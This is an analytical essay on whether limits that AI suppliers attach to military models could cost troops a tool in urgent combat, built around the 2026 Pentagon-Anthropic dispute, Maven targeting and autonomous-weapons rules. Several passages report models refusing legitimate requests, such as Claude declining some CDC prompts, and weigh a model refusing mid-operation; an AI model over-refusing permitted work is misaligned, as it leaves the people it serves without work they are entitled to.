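# Could limits on military AI tools leave troops without them in urgent combat?

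## The argument and the dispute that made it prominent

The US military buys AI models from private companies, which can attach conditions to their use. Some officials argue that these conditions endanger soldiers. They say a unit in an urgent operation could find that it can't use an AI tool it relies on for a critical task, because the contract forbids the task, the model will not perform it, or the company has switched off the service. If the unit had no time to get permission or find a substitute, people could die.

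The argument became prominent in 2025 and 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a January 2026 raid, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left people at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). In September 2026 a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Writing for the court, Judge Gregory Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that military operations could fail because models were over-constrained (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

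### Five premises

Michael's worry packs several events into one. For a limit to cost soldiers something in combat, all of the following have to be true:

1. An urgent operation depends on the AI tool.
2. The limit covers the use that the operation needs.
3. The limit takes effect in the moment, through a contract term, a refusal by the model, blocking software or a cut-off by the supplier.
4. No exception, human override or fallback (another model, or a manual procedure that can do the job) arrives in time.
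5. The blocked use would have worked.

Premises 1 to 4 settle whether the soldiers lose the tool. Since they must all hold in the same operation, the chance of that is a product:

P(tool lost) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

As an invented example, suppose half of all urgent operations depend on the tool. In a tenth of those, the limit covers the needed use; in 40% of those cases, it takes effect immediately; and in a quarter of those, no help comes in time. Troops would then lose the tool without timely help in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 of urgent operations, or 1 in 200. That risk is small for a single operation, but over a hundred urgent operations, if they are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 39%. A commander planning a long campaign may therefore reasonably worry about it.

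The word "given" matters because the four numbers are not independent. A unit that has built its planning around one model has probably let its older methods lapse, so units that depend on the tool are more likely than units in general to have no fallback. Someone who estimated the four numbers separately and multiplied them would miss this and get too low an answer. The answer can also be too high if the negotiators have already written exceptions for the emergencies they could foresee, because the limit will then cover a smaller share of urgent cases than of ordinary ones.

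Premise 5 sets how much the soldiers lose. Let q be the chance that the blocked use would have worked, B the harm that success would have prevented, and H the harm that failure would have caused, for example a strike on the wrong people. Compared with not using the tool at all, the expected loss per operation is

P(tool lost) × [q × B − (1 − q) × H]

If B and H are equal, the bracket is negative when q is below one half, which means the limit prevents harm on average. Here q is the tool's reliability in the rushed and unusual conditions that the other premises describe, and it may be lower than the tool's reliability in testing.

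People draw both weak and strong conclusions from this argument. The weakest is that the risk is worth managing, which requires only that the risk is not negligible and that the tool is worth having. Even critics of the Pentagon accept something like this. Lawfare, the national security law publication, rejected the government's measures against Anthropic but conceded that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

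A stronger conclusion is that suppliers should impose no limits. This requires showing that the expected loss exceeds whatever harm the limits prevent, and that less drastic remedies would be inadequate. A second model on the same network lowers the fourth factor, and an exception written into the contract beforehand lowers the second factor. Neither remedy requires the supplier to drop its other terms.

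The strongest conclusion is that the government should exclude any supplier that insists on limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the best short case for it. The institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything. That seems right, but it is true to some degree of every outside supplier, including one with no usage restrictions that goes bankrupt or declines to renew. The argument therefore supports keeping several suppliers at least as well as it supports expelling one. Michael drew that lesson too, telling the podcast that he wanted all the leading companies on identical terms "because I need redundancy", Ma reported. Exclusion also causes the harm the argument is meant to prevent, because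 it takes the tool away from the troops until a replacement is ready.

### What a limit acts on

Claude is a large language model, a program built on a huge set of numbers. Its developer adjusts those numbers by running a learning procedure over vast amounts of text until the program can continue a passage plausibly. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. When engineers connect it to other software, it can also carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Nobody can be sure in advance how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request, because it contains no list of permitted and forbidden jobs that an engineer could read and edit.

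A supplier's limit can affect the user in four ways. The simplest is a usage restriction, a contract term in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain things. It does not change the software, so soldiers lose the tool only if a lawyer or commander obeys the term, or if engineers never built the forbidden function into a system because the contract had prohibited it months earlier. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were of this kind. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model. The evidence for this is Anthropic's own, but the government did not dispute it.

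Refusal is different because it comes from training, and no one at the company makes a decision at that moment. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but a model may also decline a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one, or answer only part of it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

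Safeguards, in the narrow sense, are separate software that monitors requests to a model or its answers and may block them. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time. Claude Gov, the set of versions made for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores. According to the same undisputed evidence, this monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

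The last way is a cut-off, in which the supplier ends or degrades a service already in use. How easily it could do this depends a good deal on whether the model runs on the supplier's computers or the customer's.

Public discussion often conflated these four. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's limits were both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into the models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word "safeguards" for what Judge Lin described as purely contractual limits. The difference matters a great deal for the third premise, because a contract clause cannot stop a program halfway through an operation, but a trained refusal might. Claude Gov was also trained, so deleting the clause would not by itself remove that possibility.

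### From first use to the designation

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

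Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those prohibitions were in place, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record of the Pentagon identifying a supply chain risk before March 2026.

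The disagreement started in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform meant to give the department's three million staff direct access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December.

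On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general in his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He mainly stressed speed, telling the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend). He made no argument there about a tool failing in battle. The memorandum also told programme managers to build systems with components they could swap quickly. The more they succeed, the weaker the fourth premise becomes for any one supplier.

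The Maduro raid had taken place a few days earlier. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in the raid, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said its talks with partners had covered only routine technical matters. Michael later cited an executive's questions about an operation as a reason for distrust. Judge Lin noted that he had identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it. The episode shows why officials became alarmed, but troops did not lose a tool in it.

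Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government does not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the military exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

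At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already using it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, under two statutes, and a letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

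Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued the next day that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and said Anthropic would sue. The company filed in two federal courts on 9 March (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the courts reached opposite results. Meanwhile, the Pentagon began replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the work was nearly done.

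### The two cases

The Pentagon argues first that the law already limits what the military may do and that, within the law, officials who answer to the president should have the authority to decide how to fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The senior official also told Axios that the boundaries of "autonomous weapons" and "mass surveillance" are unclear, and that the military cannot negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude block one unexpectedly. In a memorandum of 2 March supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the company had claimed a role in approving operational decisions.

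Much of this does not depend on the five premises. Someone who thinks a company should have no say over lawful operations will think so even if there is no chance of troops losing a tool. We also can't infer how often soldiers would go without a tool from the claim that the Pentagon ought to have the final say.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is wrong in a democracy, and that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

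His objection on weapons was to the present technology. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them and that using these models anyway would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He was directly denying the fifth premise, at least for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The sides also disagree about what the limit would have meant during a missile attack.

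Amodei added that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of its models. The company is a party to the dispute, and his statement is about adoption in general rather than urgent combat. A failure that might occur in one of every 200 urgent operations could easily not have happened yet.

He also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as necessary. For anyone who trusts the company, this partly answers the fear of a sudden cut-off. It does not prevent Claude from refusing a request, which can happen without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

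## How far urgent operations depend on the restricted tool

Soldiers use plenty of software they could manage without. The first premise requires an urgent operation that would go much worse without the language model. Most of the public evidence concerns one program, the Maven Smart System, and language models perform only some of its functions.

### What the language model does

Palantir builds Maven for the Pentagon. The program puts intelligence from many sources on one map, where staff can find targets, choose weapons and follow the results. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have about 80,000, by the estimate in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank. Going by that guide, work on a target runs roughly like this:

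1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person checks the labels.
3. A language model reads documents and the accumulated detections. Analysts can question it in ordinary English, and it summarises, points out patterns over time or suggests courses of action.
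4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Claude was the model in step 3. A source familiar with its military use told CBS News that its main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. In the Washington Post's account, as The Decoder summarised it, Maven as a whole had a larger role, suggesting hundreds of targets, ranking them by importance and supplying their coordinates. It's unclear how much of that ranking came from Claude rather than other parts of Maven.

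The other four steps don't obviously need a language model. Without Claude, Maven could still show analysts a map with yellow boxes, but the analysts would have to read the reports themselves or give them to another model.

Language models are also used further from the fighting. Maven has one that helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. In cyber operations, a model can read large amounts of code, look for flaws and write programs that exploit or repair them. The National Security Agency was reportedly still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, after the ban (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). That suggests the agency found the model valuable, but nobody has said publicly what it used Mythos for or how urgent the work was.

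Missile defence relies on a very different kind of software. The Phalanx, a gun that US warships have carried since 1980, has its own radar and computer. They measure an incoming missile's position and speed, work out where it will be when the bullets arrive, fire the gun, track the bullets and correct the aim. Interceptor missiles work similarly. Radar guides them towards a predicted meeting point, and in many designs a sensor in the nose takes over near the end. Engineers write and test these calculations for a single job, and the weapon's own computers repeat them many times a second.

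A language model would be a poor substitute because it produces its answer one word fragment at a time, often over several seconds, and may give different answers to the same question. There's no public evidence that Claude plays any part in firing these weapons. It could still matter earlier, for example if staff used it to summarise warnings before deciding where to station the interceptors.

### How much time people have

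The time available varies enormously between these tasks:

| Time available | Typical task | What a language model adds | What staff could use instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days | Planning a campaign, moving supplies, searching code for flaws | Drafts, summaries, code | Another model, or more people |
| Hours | Building a target list, digesting a night's intelligence reports | Much of the reading and sorting | Analysts, who would get through less |
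| Minutes | Hitting a mobile launcher before it moves, stopping a network intrusion | Quick answers about what is already known | A second model that is already running, or a call to an analyst |
| Seconds | Shooting down a missile | Nothing, on public evidence | The purpose-built system, which never needed it |

The argument is more plausible for tasks that leave people minutes to act than for those in the last row, which illustrate it most vividly but depend least on the language model. For example, a crew hunting a mobile launcher might ask Maven what is known about a particular road, get no answer, and lose the launcher while someone searches the reports by hand.

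However, a task can be time-critical even if people have much longer than that, as long as they must decide before they could get outside permission or a replacement tool. A planning team with a week to work can switch to a second model in an afternoon if one is already running, but if installing one takes months, the team has to fall back on slower methods. The number of urgent operations that rely on Claude therefore depends heavily on what else the Pentagon has installed.

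### Venezuela and Iran

Very little is public about Claude's part in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. CSIS said only that the military reportedly used it through an unspecified Palantir system. Nobody has described what it did, whether the task was urgent or what the planners would have done without it. Michael was alarmed afterwards about being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", as he put it in the interview that Ma reported. He was describing the Pentagon's general position and gave no example from the raid.

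The US air campaign in Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Central Command used Claude within hours of the ban, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, but details of how it was used were not public. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Post, as cited in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at that speed and scale would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

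Jones may be right about AI, but the published numbers don't show that the strikes needed a language model. CSIS described 1,000 targets a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cited an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for her book *Project Maven*. The official said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models then added a fivefold gain. On those figures, computer vision alone would allow 1,000 targets a day, and adding a language model would raise that to about 5,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also takes the 5,000 figure from Manson's book. These are rough estimates, and the official's method is unknown. Still, the first day in Iran doesn't prove dependence on Claude unless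 there is evidence that the tenfold gain wasn't enough.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir did not announce until November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so most or all of that reduction in staff came before Claude arrived.

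The first day's work may also have been less urgent than the number of targets suggests. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, and 2,000 for the first four days in a sworn statement. With the Post's figure of about 1,000 on the first day, that leaves roughly 330 a day for the next three days and about 320 a day after that. One likely explanation is that planners had prepared much of the opening list before the war, when they had days or weeks to do it. The later rate may be the better guide to what staff could find and strike under pressure, though a shrinking supply of targets would also lower it.

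Stanley's statement raises another problem because it credits a different company's model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. He made the statement to support the government's attempt to get a lawsuit dismissed. The suit concerned a power plant serving data centres that run Grok. C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news outlet, took him to mean that US forces had used Grok to help hit the 2,000 targets. But Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven "enabled" the strikes and praising Grok for raising efficiency. CSIS, writing after the campaign, said Claude had supplied Maven's language functions up to then. If Grok was doing this work in the first four days, the Pentagon already had the alternative that Michael said it lacked, but if Claude was doing it, the 2,000 targets are not evidence that Grok can do it. The government had a reason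 to stress Grok's importance in that lawsuit, so I would not put much weight on the statement either way.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, and that peak daily use in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, rose 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level. At one point it reached around 20 billion tokens a day. Spread over 80,000 users, that would be 250,000 tokens each, about the daily limit Breaking Defense gives for a heavy civilian user. Some of this use may have come from automated agents, which can process a lot of text without anyone reading it.

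Staff were using language models heavily, but people also use a tool heavily when it is merely convenient. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this use produced. The steep rise is also slight evidence against deep dependence. If peak use had been 45 times lower shortly before, most of the staff involved had recently been doing their jobs with far less help from a language model. AI use was even less established elsewhere in the department. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees used AI.

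The case for dependence on Maven as a whole is much stronger. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A targeting cell of 20 people can't suddenly do by hand what 2,000 once did. Nothing in the public descriptions of Maven suggests that a limit on one model would disable the whole platform, although they don't cover every workflow that units have built on it. If it did, the first premise would be easy to accept.

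These figures all measure volume or speed, not accuracy. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) recounts that a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people on the first day of the campaign.

### "Not a single mission"

During the dispute Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This is mainly evidence that nobody had complained to the company, which couldn't see what the military did with Claude. If an officer had dropped a plan because the contract forbade it, or a model had refused a request, Anthropic might well never have heard.

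Even with perfect information, a record without failures would have to cover many operations to be reassuring. At the invented rate used earlier, one failure in 200 urgent operations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent operations is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 600. The war in Iran involved far more than 600 strikes, but they weren't independent, and it isn't known how many relied on Claude at an urgent moment.

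The Pentagon was in a much better position than Anthropic to notice a failure. Michael spoke of what might happen in "the next fight", and the published accounts of the raid and the air campaign don't describe troops having to abandon a task because of Anthropic's limits. Such a case could have been kept secret, but the government was defending the designation in two courts and had strong reason to describe one, at least in outline. Its silence about these two operations therefore seems more informative than Anthropic's assurance, though it doesn't prove that no failure occurred.

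### One model on the classified networks

Michael's worry was reasonable because there was no alternative. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so staff can't switch to another company's model by opening its website. Someone has to install the model on approved computers, connect it to the data and pass the security checks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to do this, using Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud services.

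Palantir's commercial customers can choose a language model to suit the task from a catalogue. Palantir says its software works with many different models, and technically that seems to be true. But very few models were available on the classified networks, so Michael could not, as he said, "just turn on a few other models that easily".

When the military relies on one supplier, more tasks have no replacement tool available in time, so a failure is more likely to leave a task undone. In September remarks that Vincent reported, Michael called relying on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He gave the example of a supplier whose model falls behind its competitors.

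### Removing Claude

The government then took Claude away, which was a rough test of whether urgent operations depended on it. If they did, the removal should have had some detectable effect.

The entire 38-day air campaign fell within the Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude. Sources told the Washington Post that the military would keep Claude until it had a replacement, according to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine. One of the Post's sources said commanders had become so dependent on Claude that if Amodei told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. When officials set the phase-out just before a war, they evidently thought that losing Claude overnight would hurt but that the military could give it up within six months.

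Anthropic described the danger in similar terms. On 5 March, Amodei said the company's top priority was that troops should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations" (The Washington Times, 2026). Both sides had some reason to play up the military's need for Claude, since that need made Michael's alarm look justified and Anthropic's product look valuable.

Some users moved away from Claude quickly. On 20 March, during the air campaign, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. He was following department guidance and didn't say whether the Marines had another model ready. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence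 tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

The central systems took longer. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), although Stanley said in a statement that month that Grok was already in use in Maven. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Six months from Trump's order was the end of August, so the move finished about a month late.

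Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But he was in charge of the replacement, and he published no test results. Users were also comparing new models with whichever version of Claude the military had installed earlier. AI improves so quickly that they might have been just as pleased with a newer Claude.

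Evidence of harm is equally thin. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, and did not blame the removal of Claude. Kane and Chaudhry noted that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, but did not link this to the migration. Agencies may also have been harmed by being unable to adopt new models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, reported that some federal agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model and were waiting for permission, although their report was about the government generally.

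No public source identifies a mission that removing Claude delayed, a capability that troops lost, or the cost of the migration. This counts against the idea that Claude was irreplaceable, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in an emergency. Staff had months of warning and could keep using the old model while they set up the new ones, whereas the troops in Michael's scenario lose the tool halfway through an operation. The 38-day campaign was also over by the time most of the work moved, so the replacements may not yet have faced the same pressure.

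### How far more suppliers help

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its secret and most highly classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates for when their models would be available. It also expanded its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, adding Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

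The eight suppliers provide fewer than eight substitutes for Claude. Michael himself described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which provide the computers and services that models run on. Several models may also share the same cloud or Palantir software, and a fault there would disable all of those models at once.

A second model can still reduce the risk a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each model fails to help with 2% of urgent requests. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 1 request in 2,500. But the failures probably aren't independent, because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to decline similar things. A request that one model refuses is therefore more likely than average to defeat another. If the second model fails on half of the requests that defeat the first, both fail on 1% of requests. The second model then halves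 the risk, whereas with independent failures it would cut the risk by a factor of 50. Contract terms can overlap in the same way if several suppliers insist on the same exception.

Staff also need to know how the second model behaves on the task, and the model needs access to the same data. Kane and Chaudhry pointed out that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier to eight without a matching increase in the people and facilities it uses to evaluate models. They warned that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. A unit with hours to complete a task might manage with a model it has barely tried, but a unit with a few minutes to find a launcher would need to have practised the switch beforehand. The Pentagon has not published how many units have done so.

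## Which uses the limits cover, and the missile-attack question

The second premise is that an urgent operation needs a use that the limit forbids. A unit can depend heavily on a model and still lose nothing to a restriction on something it doesn't need to do. How likely an operation is to need a forbidden use depends on which of Anthropic's terms one reads. Anthropic had at least three sets, and the strictest did not bind soldiers, though it is easy to quote it as if it did.

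### Three sets of terms

Ordinary customers accept Anthropic's public usage policy. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* quoted two of the policy's clauses. One bars customers from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons". The other bars them from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and it mentions "battlefield management applications". The outlet noted that the second clause protects everyone, not only Americans. A unit that obeyed it could hardly use Claude in Maven, because enemy soldiers don't consent to being tracked.

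Anthropic's partners had agreed to the looser military terms, which allowed intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic said in February that the military was using Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic's public policy is therefore a poor guide to what soldiers could do with the model.

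The third set is the two restrictions that remained after Anthropic gave up the rest in the negotiations over GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans. In public, Amodei wrote of "fully autonomous weapons" instead of "lethal autonomous warfare," and the two phrases don't cover the same things. Shooting down an incoming missile isn't lethal in the ordinary sense, because nobody is on board, but a system that did it without human help could well be a fully autonomous weapon.

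The surveillance limit seldom affects combat abroad. It could matter if an urgent search of foreign intelligence swept up Americans' messages, or if officials searched bulk phone records at home for an attacker's accomplices. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave the widest reading of the limit, that any mass data collection someone asks an AI to look at is mass surveillance "by simple definition". Under that reading, the limit would rule out the phone-record search, however urgent. A narrower reading might allow a search that starts from a named suspect.

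### Michael's account of earlier contracts

The Pentagon's best evidence that a supplier's terms could cover ordinary combat comes from a talk Michael gave on 3 March 2026, a few days after the ban. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that Michael had reviewed AI contracts signed under the Biden administration and found dozens of restrictions on the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. "You couldn't plan an operation … if it would potentially lead to kinetics," Michael said, using the military's term for explosions and other physical force.

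If a clause like that were in force, the second premise would hold for almost every urgent combat operation. Michael did not name the supplier, but he probably meant Anthropic's terms, because Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems when Michael did his review, according to Stone. Michael also didn't publish the clause or say when it applied.

His account is hard to reconcile with what the military was doing by January. Anthropic said Claude was helping to plan operations. Michael himself complained in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a military use of Claude that was "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. If he was referring to the Maduro raid, as seems likely, by his own account the terms allowed the use of Claude in an operation that plainly involved force. Anthropic may have relaxed stricter terms in the older contracts,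 or officials may have read a vague clause more strictly than the company intended.

Either way, the two sides were not fighting over this clause in February, when only two limits were left. Michael's story does support a more modest complaint, that a company writing rules for businesses and the public can easily forbid ordinary military work by accident. A planner who takes those rules seriously would then lose the tool. Michael told DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026), that he wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications".

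### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon helps show what the weapons limit covers. Under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The previous version, from 2012, used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

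This definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, as long as they can select and attack targets without further input. The Phalanx gun meets the definition when it runs automatically. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Before the Pentagon develops an autonomous weapon, three of its most senior officials must approve it, and three must do so again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review. To fall under the main exemption, a system must meet all of these conditions:

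- An operator supervises it and can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- It selects only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- It is for local defence, "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" (a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one).
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

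A similar exemption covers systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations. These systems are exempt only from the senior review. The Pentagon must still test them, check that they are lawful, and design them so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known.

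Even that directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, pointed out. It sets out who must approve a weapon and how to test it. A supplier that forbids fully autonomous weapons is therefore stricter than the Pentagon, and an "all lawful uses" clause would remove that extra restriction.

### Four hard cases

Michael's favourite example was a drone swarm attacking a military base faster than people can react. The directive exempts a supervised system that shoots down the drones, provided it meets the conditions above. Anthropic's limit probably permits it too. The company said that every version of its proposed contract allowed "missile defense and similar uses", and stopping drones on their way to a base closely resembles missile defence. The answer would change if the system also attacked the people launching the drones, since it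 would then be choosing human targets.

Soldiers can also lose this capability when no supplier has restricted it, if officers hold back because of a rule that doesn't exist. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The 2012 directive, then in force, allowed supervised systems to select targets for this kind of defence. Officers could hold back in the same way if they misunderstood a contract clause.

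The directive permits AI to **rank targets for a person to approve**. It treats pointing out potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones as semi-autonomous functions, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. A limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover this use either, because a person still chooses. Asaro told Scientific American that such work falls outside the strict definition, but it still worried him. He pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly used AI to produce very long target lists for a human operator to approve.

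The approval can involve very little review. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, the officer would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers could spend about 14 minutes on each. The directive's definition treats both arrangements alike, although the law of war still requires care in each attack. Anthropic's limit, as the company described it publicly, sets no minimum time either. If 86 seconds is too short, the problem is how the military uses its people, which the disputed limits would not change.

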